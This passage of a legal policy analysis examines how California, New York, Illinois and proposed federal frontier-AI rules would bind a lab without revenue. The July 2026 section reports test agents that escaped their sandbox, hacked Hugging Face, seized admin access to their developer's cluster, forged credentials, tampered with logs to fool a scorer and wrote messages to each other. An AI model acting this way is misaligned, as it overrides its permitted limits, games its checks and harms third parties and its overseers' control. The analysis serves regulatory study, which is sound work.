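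Several of the Illinois duties apply to frontier developers without revenue. As in New York, such developers may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and they must publish a brief transparency report if they deploy a model. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General within 72 hours. They also may not prevent employees who work on the risk of such incidents from reporting a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or punish them for doing so. The act creates no private right to sue, so a dismissed employee would probably have to rely on the state's Whistleblower Act, which SB 315 amended to cover these reports.

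It's unclear whether Illinois can impose these duties on a lab in California. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) treats the act as covering developers that develop, deploy or operate a frontier model at least partly in Illinois. In the act itself, that wording appears only in the section on disclosure statements, and there is no general clause like New York's section 1425. But Illinois courts presume that a statute doesn't apply outside the state unless its text clearly shows the legislature wanted it to. The example lab is therefore probably outside the act while it has no staff, servers or users in Illinois.

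The table assumes that the lab has opened research offices in New York City and Chicago, where staff help develop the model, and still has no revenue.

| | New York's 2025 bill | New York from 2027 | Illinois from 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test for the main duties | Over $100 million of training compute | Over $500 million of revenue | Over $500 million of revenue |
| Does the lab meet it? | Yes | No | No |
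| Must it have a published safety plan? | Yes, probably before using the model to build a successor | No | No |
| Must it report a theft of weights that injures nobody? | Yes, if the theft shows an increased risk of critical harm | No | No |
| Does the act protect staff who report dangers? | No | No | Yes, if they work on incident risk |
| Highest penalty for hiding a reportable incident | $10 million, then $30 million | None | None |

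The last row has the same explanation in both laws that take effect in January. Illinois sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but only for large frontier developers. It also copied New York's $1,000 daily penalty for "any person" with a "large frontier model", a term neither law defines. In California, late redrafting may explain why the penalty section left out smaller developers. But the Illinois Senate adopted four amendments to its own bill and still left them out, so a court would find it hard to treat the omission as an accident, although the legislators could have copied a mistake along with the text.

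Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up roughly 40% of the American AI market, according to Dougherty. A company that sells AI models can't easily give up that many customers to avoid a law. The example lab has no customers, so it can stay outside the New York and Illinois laws by keeping its staff and servers out of both states.

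## July 2026: unreleased models break into another company's systems

California's most substantial requirement for the example lab is to report critical safety incidents. New York and Illinois will require such reports from 2027. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing internally left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The California office that receives incident reports concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the incident.

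### What happened and who disclosed it

Hugging Face was the first to disclose the intrusion, on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said that an autonomous AI system had carried out the intrusion from start to finish. The system had reached some internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its site. It informed law enforcement, but it didn't yet know whose model was responsible.

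OpenAI linked the attack to its own models on 20 July and disclosed this the next day. OpenAI (2026) attributed the attack to GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable prototype, and added a week later that it had never intended to release the prototype. It published a fuller account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on 26 August. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could hack, with reduced safeguards, and the models searched for the answers to the test. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. The prototype did most of this, but GPT-5.6 Sol also copied some private test data into a public dataset. The models used accounts on four other outside services and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data.

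About 700 agents, copies of a model working on their own, attacked Hugging Face over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). That count comes from investigators at METR and Redwood Research, whom OpenAI let in voluntarily. Mission Local reported that they had agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how the company handled the incident.

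OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check more than 141,000 of its own cybersecurity test runs. Three of its models, including a research model not meant for general release, had got into three organisations' systems, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic began its review on 23 July, identified the incidents the next day and notified the organisations on 27 July. Constantin's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026) notes that Meta disclosed a similar event at around the same time.

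### Whether California required a report

OpenAI is a large frontier developer, so all of SB 53's duties apply to it, and the Attorney General can seek penalties if it breaks them. According to Constantin, Politico reported that the break-in nevertheless fell outside the law's disclosure rules. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services testified that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) find that it clearly falls outside three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident, but only arguably outside the fourth.

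Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. The two companies' statements do not describe any theft of such weights, and nobody was hurt.

Under SB 53, loss of control of a frontier model is also reportable only if it causes death or injury. The agents spent days doing things that nobody had told them to do, which most people would call a loss of control. The law doesn't define the phrase, and OpenAI wrote only of "the possibility of loss-of-control incidents". But even if OpenAI had acknowledged a loss of control, it wouldn't have had to report the incident, because no one was injured.

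Harm from a catastrophic risk is a closer fit, because July's events involved both an unsupervised cyberattack and models evading their developer's control. But nobody was hurt, and the definition otherwise requires a risk of more than $1 billion in property damage. The act counts intangible property, according to the text in AGORA, so stolen data could contribute to that total, though Arnold and Llerena describe the monetary harm as limited. A risk of a billion-dollar loss hasn't materialised until something close to that loss occurs, so there is only a weak case that it materialised as soon as the attack began, however small the damage.

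The remaining kind of incident is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. It requires no injury or damage, but every part of its definition could be disputed.

When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, the public didn't know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. By the end of August, Greenblatt (2026) had reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents had tried to tamper with logs so that the test's scorer would accept their cheating. OpenAI's timeline also shows that agents forged administrator credentials for one of its internal systems on 13 July. Forging credentials to get past a company's access controls is much easier to describe as deception than the log tampering, which may have been aimed only at the scorer, and the scorer isn't obviously a form of monitoring.

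The law's exclusion covers only evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer, and OpenAI's was designed to elicit hacking. Arnold and Llerena also think this element is arguably met. Some of the agents' misconduct had in any case begun in May, during training runs rather than evaluations. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* described the exclusion too broadly, reporting that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running.

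The hardest requirement to satisfy is a materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena point out that most improvements in a model's abilities increase the possible consequences of its actions, and that an attack with limited damage falls far short of mass harm. But OpenAI called the event an "unprecedented cyber incident" and later a "warning shot", which will make it hard for the company to argue that it learned nothing new about the danger.

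The wording also requires the deception itself to demonstrate the increased risk. The break-in at Hugging Face was alarming mainly for the hacking, and most of it took place before the agents forged the credentials. The best evidence of danger and the best evidence of deception therefore come from different acts. A court might treat everything the agents did that month as one episode, in which case a report was probably due. If it considered the acts separately, the state's conclusion would be right. Snow testified 16 days before OpenAI and the outside investigators published their detailed findings, so the state's view at the hearing didn't reflect them. Even so, it would be hard to penalise OpenAI for reading the law the same way as the office that receives the reports.

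If a report was due, the deadline depends on when OpenAI discovered the incident. If it did so on 20 July, the 15-day deadline was 4 August. But OpenAI says an internal team noticed in late May that agents were leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission, although the leaders who handled a related security problem in July didn't grasp what this meant. If the law had clearly covered those early events, a report would have been due by mid-June, more than three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

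Arnold and Llerena object that a developer often can't tell whether an incident shows deception or increased risk until someone has investigated it, and reports are supposed to supply that information. The state wouldn't have learned much from a report, either. Its reporting form has to cover only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use, and OpenAI voluntarily published far more than that.

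A similar break-in in 2027 would raise the same doubts in New York and Illinois, which use California's definition. New York's 72-hour reporting deadline would make no difference if the law didn't require the break-in to be reported.

### OpenAI asks for a stricter law

On 21 August, OpenAI's global affairs team asked California to amend SB 53. In a LinkedIn post quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, it proposed that developers monitor frontier models in training or evaluation for "potential serious incidents", which it defined as conduct that could "bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. OpenAI also wanted the law to require stronger cybersecurity throughout model development.

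This definition closely matches the attack on Hugging Face but leaves out much else. It covers only harm to third parties, so it excludes the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own research cluster. It also excludes a model that hides its actions from its developer's staff, and it would exclude one that shut down a hospital's computers without exposing any confidential information. But the word "could" makes the definition broader, because developers would have to look for near misses as well as successful attacks.

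In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, writes that the company had also argued in California for a duty to notify victims. A developer would have to give an organisation "prompt written notice" if, during development or evaluation, a model got past the organisation's security without authorisation and materially accessed, altered or destroyed its protected systems or confidential information. This duty would cover the hospital, but the state and the public would not necessarily hear about the incident. Lehane supports reporting other serious incidents under federal law.

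Arnold and Llerena would go considerably further and have developers report model theft and loss of control even when nobody is harmed, along with unexpected events that reveal dangerous capabilities or security failures. They also favour regular reports on models the public can't use, and powers for officials to investigate. These proposals would cover a lab without products better than OpenAI's proposals would, because the lab would have to report a dangerous event even if it stayed inside the lab's own network.

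Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) that monitoring duties might be necessary but could become a "moat" protecting OpenAI from smaller competitors (*OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). OpenAI had made a similar argument about costs in an August 2025 letter to Governor Newsom, when it was seeking fewer state rules. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados tras el incidente* notes that the letter didn't name SB 53, although Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that OpenAI lobbied against the bill.

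The objection about costs is fair for a start-up with little money, but much weaker for a lab as well funded as the example lab. But an amendment limited to large frontier developers, as most of SB 53's duties are, wouldn't reach the example lab.

No amendment appears to have followed. Constantin noted that OpenAI made its request when the legislative session was nearly over. On 9 September, Lehane endorsed four other California bills that had passed the legislature, covering independent safety assessors, AI auditors, children's use of chatbots and the screening of gene-synthesis orders. In November, *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi, 2026), still listed adequate reporting of serious incidents as something California needed to secure.

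Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes its vetoed predecessor, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. Newsom's office told Mission Local that SB 53 was designed to be updated as threats change.

### The same break-in at the example lab

OpenAI never planned to release the prototype behind most of the July attack, and the example lab has only that kind of model. If the lab's model did the same thing in February 2027, with nobody hurt and limited damage, the lab could adopt the state's reading of July's events and report nothing. Even if it concealed a reportable incident, it would face no civil penalty under SB 53.

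The lab might also fail to notice what its models are doing. OpenAI found that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face, but it hadn't been running that monitoring on the tests involved. In a test that OpenAI created afterwards, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases when they ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. A lab that sells nothing has no customer version of its model to take such protections from, and SB 53 doesn't require it to build them for its own staff.

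Voluntary disclosure is unreliable, even at a company under close public scrutiny. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged on 5 September that it hadn't publicly disclosed an earlier episode in which its agents wrote to outside websites. Outside researchers had found about 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki for software developers. The European code of practice that OpenAI has signed sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but the episode didn't fit neatly into either category, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

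Authorities can put pressure on OpenAI in ways they couldn't with the example lab. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack. He had signed a binding agreement with OpenAI that included security commitments when the company restructured in 2025, according to *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026) from Shopifreaks, a newsletter relaying Politico's reporting. A coalition of 15 states has also demanded information from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The example lab has no such agreement, and because it has no customers, officials have less opportunity to use consumer protection law against it.

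Employees who worked on these risks could still report the danger under SB 53's whistleblower protections. The company the model attacked could sue for its losses, but would first have to find out whose model it was. Hugging Face didn't know whose model had attacked it when it published its disclosure on 16 July, and learned only because OpenAI came forward.

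## Government testing before release, and the bills in Congress

American and British government agencies test some frontier models before the developers release them. The testing is voluntary and is arranged around the developer's launch plans, and no lab without products is known to have signed up. Proposals in Congress would make some outside checks compulsory. The main one, the FRONTIER Act, would also let the government order a lab to stop using its own model, even one it had never released.

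### How testing before release works

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests AI models for the US government. Under its earlier name, the US AI Safety Institute, it signed its first testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. It added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. By then it had renegotiated the earlier partnerships to fit the Trump administration's AI policy and completed more than 40 evaluations, according to ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (2026). All five companies sell AI products, and SSI is not one of them.

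The agreements let CAISI test a model before and after its public release. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) adds that developers may hand over versions with reduced safeguards or none, which show what a model can do when it doesn't refuse. Experts from other agencies can take part through a task force on AI and national security.

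President Trump added a second channel with an executive order on 2 June 2026. The National Security Agency runs classified tests of models' hacking abilities (Ropes & Gray, *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order*, 2026). The government uses such tests to decide which models are "covered frontier models" (JURIST, *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*, 2026). Developers can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before release. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advises them to allow for that period in their launch schedules.

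Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026, so a full 30-day window before release would have opened on 2 August. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, American testers got access to the model but the UK AI Security Institute did not. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, told a parliamentary committee that it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before that model's release.

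Developers outside these arrangements can't easily find out what the government is looking for. Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House went through its vetting framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others on 4 August but had no plans to publish it. The example lab therefore could not check its model against the framework.

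### What follows from a bad result

CAISI has no legal power to stop a release, and the June order didn't give it any. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026) notes that the order expressly disclaims any authority to require licences or clearance for AI models. A developer that gets a worrying result can fix the model, delay it, or release it anyway. Companies sometimes hold models back. OpenAI pulled the planned GPT-6.1 Astra in the autumn because of alignment failures, according to the newsletter thezvi, though it released the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol a day later.

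In practice, the government has intervened more than the order suggests. ARI (2026), an advocacy group that wants federal legislation, wrote in August that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". The clearest case is the export restrictions that halted access to two of Anthropic's models. The restrictions lasted from 12 to 30 June, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that they barred Anthropic from releasing the models to any foreign national.

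Export controls could in principle affect a lab that releases nothing. American export rules can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign employee as an export, even inside the United States. If the government imposed such controls on the example lab's model, some of its 60 staff might need a licence to work on it. Doing so would be a much more aggressive use of the power than delaying a launch, and officials would first have to know the model existed.

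### Whether Washington cut off the UK institute

The UK AI Security Institute, set up in 2023, also relies on companies to volunteer their models. In September 2026 the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American authorities had tested them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, which cites Politico. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. Soon afterwards, Thezvi described the White House as "actively cutting off" the institute.

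This was a fair description of the immediate effect, although the White House had asked only that the United States go first. The British testers examine models before launch, so they could miss their chance if the American review took all the available time. On 22 September the two companies released Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the models reportedly covered by the request.

The report is now out of date. On 12 October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute would keep its access to the most powerful models before release. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* describes this as a reversal of American policy. Narayan was confident that the institute would test the latest generation of models, but he also told Bloomberg that a country relying on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence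 of any outcome".

The dispute affected only companies with a model to release. A senior American official defended the request, telling Politico it was the policy for "every new frontier model that comes out". The example lab hasn't released its model, so neither government would be expecting it.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump signed a two-page accord at the White House with six executives: Elon Musk of xAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Sundar Pichai of Google. Other guests, including Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos, attended but did not sign, according to Free Press Journal's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*. No lab without products signed. Nvidia has invested in SSI, but its signature doesn't commit SSI to anything.

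The accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding", and its authors suggest only that it "may make sense to codify" the commitments later, as Eastland (2026), in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, reports. The signatories commit themselves to four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment "during training and deployment", and keep it from hacking other systems
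- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems

The reference to training is useful because it applies before any release. But Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the accord as addressed to companies "training and deploying frontier models". The example lab trains a model but doesn't deploy it, so even if it wanted to follow the accord, it could reasonably wonder whether the accord was meant to cover it.

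The passages of the accord quoted in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* require a company to "partner with" an outside evaluator, but they don't require the evaluator to work inside the company or specify how often it should look or what it may see. An auditor who visited once a year and read the paperwork would satisfy the wording. Thezvi nonetheless took the accord as a call for embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company and have continuing access to its models and staff. OpenAI has since gone further than the wording requires by allowing embedded evaluators in some form, as thezvi noted in early December.

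### Two proposals for a federal law

Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, introduced the FRONTIER Act with four colleagues on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on Hugging Face. The bill, H.R. 9925, is pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*. Competing proposals include a Senate draft by John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz, and a draft that Anthropic has been showing to congressional offices. Politico published Anthropic's draft on 16 October.

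The table compares the FRONTIER Act as introduced with Anthropic's draft. The trigger in the right-hand column comes from the policy framework that Anthropic published in June and based the draft on. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) and Quartz (2026) describe that framework.

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | More than 10^26 operations; heavier duties also require both revenue and spending | More than 10^25 operations, and over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in AI research spending |
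| Internal use | All frontier developers report incidents; large ones also summarise the risks of internal use | A court could halt it |
| Who can block a model | The Secretary of Commerce, by order | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
| State laws | Overrides rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting | Overrides rules in the same areas, and possibly state powers to halt a model |
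| Is the example lab covered? | Yes, in the lowest tier | Only if it spends more than $1 billion a year |

### What the FRONTIER Act would require of the example lab

An earlier discussion draft of this legislation used only revenue to decide who was covered. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post from the Canary Institute, calls the result the "Ilya loophole", after Ilya Sutskever, because a rich lab without revenue could train frontier models and have no obligations. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) closes part of the loophole because it defines a frontier developer as California does, with no minimum revenue.

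The main gain is in incident reporting. If a thief copied the example lab's weights and nobody was hurt, California wouldn't require a report. The FRONTIER Act would, because it counts any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights as a critical safety incident. It also drops California's requirement that a loss of control cause death or injury. The lab would have to report within 72 hours of having enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident had occurred.

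A break-in like the one in July would probably be reportable too, but the bill doesn't define "loss of control", so a company could argue that it never lost control of agents it could switch off. In its post, the Canary Institute interprets the phrase as covering any model that escapes its test environment, and recommends a definition that would settle the question.

The FRONTIER Act's penalty section covers every frontier developer, unlike those in the three state laws. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. If the example lab concealed the theft for 100 days after the deadline, it could owe $100 million, or 1.4% of what it has raised. The Attorney General could also seek an injunction to make it report.

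The public would still learn very little about such a lab under the bill. A frontier developer would have to publish a transparency report only when it deploys a model, as in California. Incident reports would be confidential, and the public register would list only large developers. SSI could therefore disclose almost as little as it does now. The prediction in the Canary Institute's post that the bill would show "what Ilya's been up to" seems too hopeful.

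The Commerce Department might not learn much either. The bill gives it no power to demand documents or question staff about a suspected incident, and contains no whistleblower protections.

### Revenue in the higher tiers

A large frontier developer would have to publish a safety framework, hire an outside auditor every year, register its owners, and send the government regular summaries of the risks from internal use. A developer counts as large only if it and its affiliates had both more than $50 million in gross revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous 36 months. A lab that spent $10 billion and earned no revenue would stay in the lowest tier.

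The bill doesn't define gross revenue, so the question of interest comes back, and this time it could change the answer. At 4% a year, the example lab's $7 billion would earn $840 million over three years. Even a much smaller balance would be enough:

$50 million ÷ (3 × 0.04) ≈ $417 million.

If interest counts as revenue, almost any lab able to spend $1 billion would meet the revenue threshold. Interest probably doesn't count, for the same reasons as in California, which would leave the example lab below the threshold. But sponsors who wanted to cover such labs could remove the doubt by replacing "and" with "or".

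Whether the lab meets the bill's $1 billion spending test depends partly on whether it rents or buys its computers. Its final training run would have cost about $280 million at rental prices, so it would need another $720 million of salaries, experiments, failed runs and other development costs to reach the threshold. Buying enough H100s to finish that run in 100 days would have cost around $2.6 billion. The bill counts spending whether or not the accounts treat it as an investment, so the purchase alone would put the lab well over $1 billion.

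The Under Secretary of Commerce who would run the scheme could raise the thresholds but not lower them, so officials couldn't fix the revenue test by regulation. The definition of an affiliate also looks faulty, because it refers only to control "through an intermediary". Read literally, it leaves out a parent company that owns a lab directly, which the drafters presumably meant to include.

A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and more than $10 billion in spending would have to hire a licensed verifier to assess its safety measures continuously. This would cover about five companies, according to an estimate in the Canary Institute's post.

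### An order to stop using a model

The power to block a model covers all frontier developers, including the example lab. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use if the model presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". This means a present or impending catastrophic risk, with the same casualty and damage thresholds as California's law.

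Suppose the Secretary served a provisional order on the example lab on 1 March 2027, telling it to stop using its model for research. The lab would normally have had notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too urgent to allow that. It could apply for a hearing by 11 March, and the Secretary would then have 30 days to decide. The provisional order would lapse on 15 April at the latest. If the Secretary replaced it with a final order on 12 April, the suspension would last until 11 July, and each renewal would need a new finding of danger. The lab could challenge the final order in court, but before that order was issued, it could challenge the provisional one only on constitutional grounds.

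The order would also cover any later model trained in substantial part on the suspended model's outputs, so a lab whose model is helping to build its successor couldn't avoid the suspension by moving its staff to the new model. Breaking the order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who broke it wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

The Secretary would need to hear about the danger in time. Licensed verifiers must report an imminent catastrophic risk within 72 hours, but they work only at the largest companies. At the example lab, the warning would have to come from the lab's own incident report or an employee. A report of a stolen model might give the Secretary some reason to act, but theft alone wouldn't show that a disaster was imminent.

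The lab might also argue that the bill doesn't apply to it. The bill's definition of a frontier model depends on its definition of a foundation model, which requires that someone make the model available or use it "in interstate or foreign commerce". The example lab sells nothing and works only in California. In *Gulf Oil v. Copp Paving* (1974), the Supreme Court held that sales of asphalt within California were not "in commerce" under two antitrust laws, even though the asphalt went into interstate highways. The lab's argument is still weak, because its agents probably fetch software and data from other states, and the lab may rent servers there. Congress could rule the argument out by covering models that *affect* interstate commerce.

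### What would happen to the state laws

The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in the three areas shown in the table. The word "new" leaves some doubt about whether the bar covers laws already in force, but the sponsors clearly intend it to. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets.

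For the example lab, this would mostly replace weak reporting duties with a stronger one, but it might also remove one duty. California prohibits any frontier developer from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act prohibits knowingly false statements only in transparency reports, which the lab doesn't publish. If the federal act displaced California's rule, the lab could mislead the public about the danger of its model without breaking either act, though general fraud law would still apply.

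California's whistleblower protections would probably survive, because they cover what employees may disclose rather than what a developer must disclose. They already protect reports to federal authorities about serious dangers, so an engineer at the example lab could still warn the Commerce Department.

The federal duties could also disappear while the ban on state rules remains. The bill has no clause linking the two, as the Canary Institute's post points out, so a court that struck down the reporting sections might leave the ban in place.

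### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic's June framework would cover a developer with more than $500 million in AI revenue *or* more than $1 billion in AI research spending. If the draft bill keeps this test, it could cover a lab that has never sold anything. The example lab's training run cost 28% of the $1 billion threshold, so the rules would not cover the lab in most years unless its other research costs were high. In a year when it spent more than $1 billion, it would have to test its models, publish a safety plan, protect whistleblowers, report serious incidents and submit to regular review by an outside evaluator.

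The FRONTIER Act would therefore place a few duties on every lab without revenue. Under Anthropic's test, the biggest spenders among those labs would have a full set of duties and the rest would have none.

It is less clear what the draft would require a covered lab to disclose about internal use. In a comment quoted in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, argues that the draft is weaker on this subject than existing state laws. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic proposed that developers publish regular reports on their overall risk as well as reports on individual models. The regular reports would be more useful for a lab that releases no model, because they don't depend on a release.

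Anthropic's draft bill would make it much harder for the government to halt a model than the FRONTIER Act would. Commerce would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, and no other federal body could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Nathan Calvin, another critic whom thezvi quotes, objects that officials would have to explain why no alternative would work, and that the judge would have to consider the harm to the developer. Anthropic has reasons to want a judge involved. The government forced it to suspend its best models for nearly three weeks in June, and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI accepts that a president could abuse a broad shutdown power, though he still considers the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

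The blocking power also leaves out one of the four categories of catastrophic risk in Anthropic's June framework. Quartz describes that category as AI that speeds up AI development. Reports of the draft mention only biological weapons, cyberattacks and escape from the developer's control as grounds for halting a model. The missing category would most obviously apply to a lab that uses its model to build a stronger one.

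Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied in a statement that the company would revise the wording on state laws. thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* reproduces the statement. Cimino wants states to keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a lab's ability to shut down a model. He also said that a request to block a model should rest on an independent evaluator's assessment. A lab below the spending threshold wouldn't need an evaluator, so Commerce might have no assessment to take to the judge.

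### Testing without a launch

Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported in May that officials want to understand a model's risks before it reaches the market. Both the CAISI agreements and the June order therefore schedule tests around release. If the example lab signed a CAISI agreement, the agreement would set no date for the first test. A bad result would also have less effect. At OpenAI it can delay a launch, but the example lab already uses its model and would have to decide whether to take it away from its own researchers.

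Testing doesn't have to wait for a release. An embedded evaluator can examine a model while staff are training it and see how they use it afterwards. The FRONTIER Act shows how a legislature could require this, with deadlines that don't depend on a release. Its licensed verifiers would have to report at least every six months, covering internal use, and warn the government within seven days if they concluded that an earlier favourable assessment no longer held.

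Testing at milestones would be cheaper, since evaluators would come only at set points. At a steady rate, the example lab's model would have passed 10^26 operations on day 50 of its 100-day run. A test then might have caught some dangerous abilities early, but the model would have been only half trained. A better time would be just before the staff first used the finished model for their own work, because that is the nearest thing this lab has to a launch. Further training can make a model more capable, so the lab would need to repeat the test after major changes, or when it gave the model new powers such as unsupervised internet access.

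These methods answer the technical objection, but a voluntary scheme would still have trouble attracting such a lab. OpenAI and Anthropic have launches that the government can obstruct and customers who may want reassurance. The example lab has neither. Its unpublished research is most of what its investors have paid for, and each outsider with access to that research or to the weights adds some risk of a leak. An investor could make outside testing a condition of its funding. Nvidia has signed an accord that calls for independent evaluators, so it would be well placed to ask this of SSI, but there is no report that it has.

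A compulsory testing scheme would have to cover labs without revenue, which the FRONTIER Act's verifier rule does not cover. It would also have to require labs to give notice before they reach a milestone, because otherwise only the lab would know that a test was due. A 2023 executive order, since revoked, required similar notice from developers planning large training runs.

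## Three other designs: a US reporting order, China and South Korea

President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to notify the US government of large training runs, whether under way or planned, so the example lab would have had to report before its model existed. China's rules for generative AI services and South Korea's AI Basic Act apply to companies that provide AI to others, so the example lab has no obligations under either, even if it moved to Shanghai or Seoul.

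### What Executive Order 14110 asked for

In section 4.2 of *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), President Biden told the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" potential dual-use foundation models. These were large general-purpose models that performed well at dangerous tasks or could easily be modified to do so. The order's examples were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, finding and exploiting software flaws, and evading human control through deception.

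The companies had to report on three subjects:

- the training they were doing or planning, and how they protected it against sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they protected those
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for flaws and dangerous abilities, and what the company had done in response

Biden's order added a compute threshold, which avoided long disputes over whether a half-trained model was dangerous enough to count. Until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, it had to apply the reporting duty to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA. The duty applied regardless of sales, revenue or release.

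As in California's law, the threshold referred to a model that "was trained" with that much compute. But a lab in the middle of a training run couldn't have used this wording to avoid reporting, because the duty expressly covered planned training.

Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them. The threshold was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s at 10^15 operations a second each. The example lab would have needed about 58,000 H100s to finish its run in 100 days, so at that rate its cluster seems to fall below the threshold. With less precise numbers, an H100 can do roughly twice as many operations a second, which would put the cluster above the threshold. If the lab rented its chips, their owner would have had to file the report. The owner had to give the cluster's location and total computing power, but not what an American customer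 was training on it.

### The Defense Production Act

A president needs authority from Congress to demand reports from private companies. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president ensure that American industry can supply the national defence. Section 705 allows the government to require reports, inspect premises and take sworn testimony from "any person", including to study what industry can supply. Wilfully ignoring such a demand is a crime, punishable by up to a year in prison and a fine of up to $10,000.

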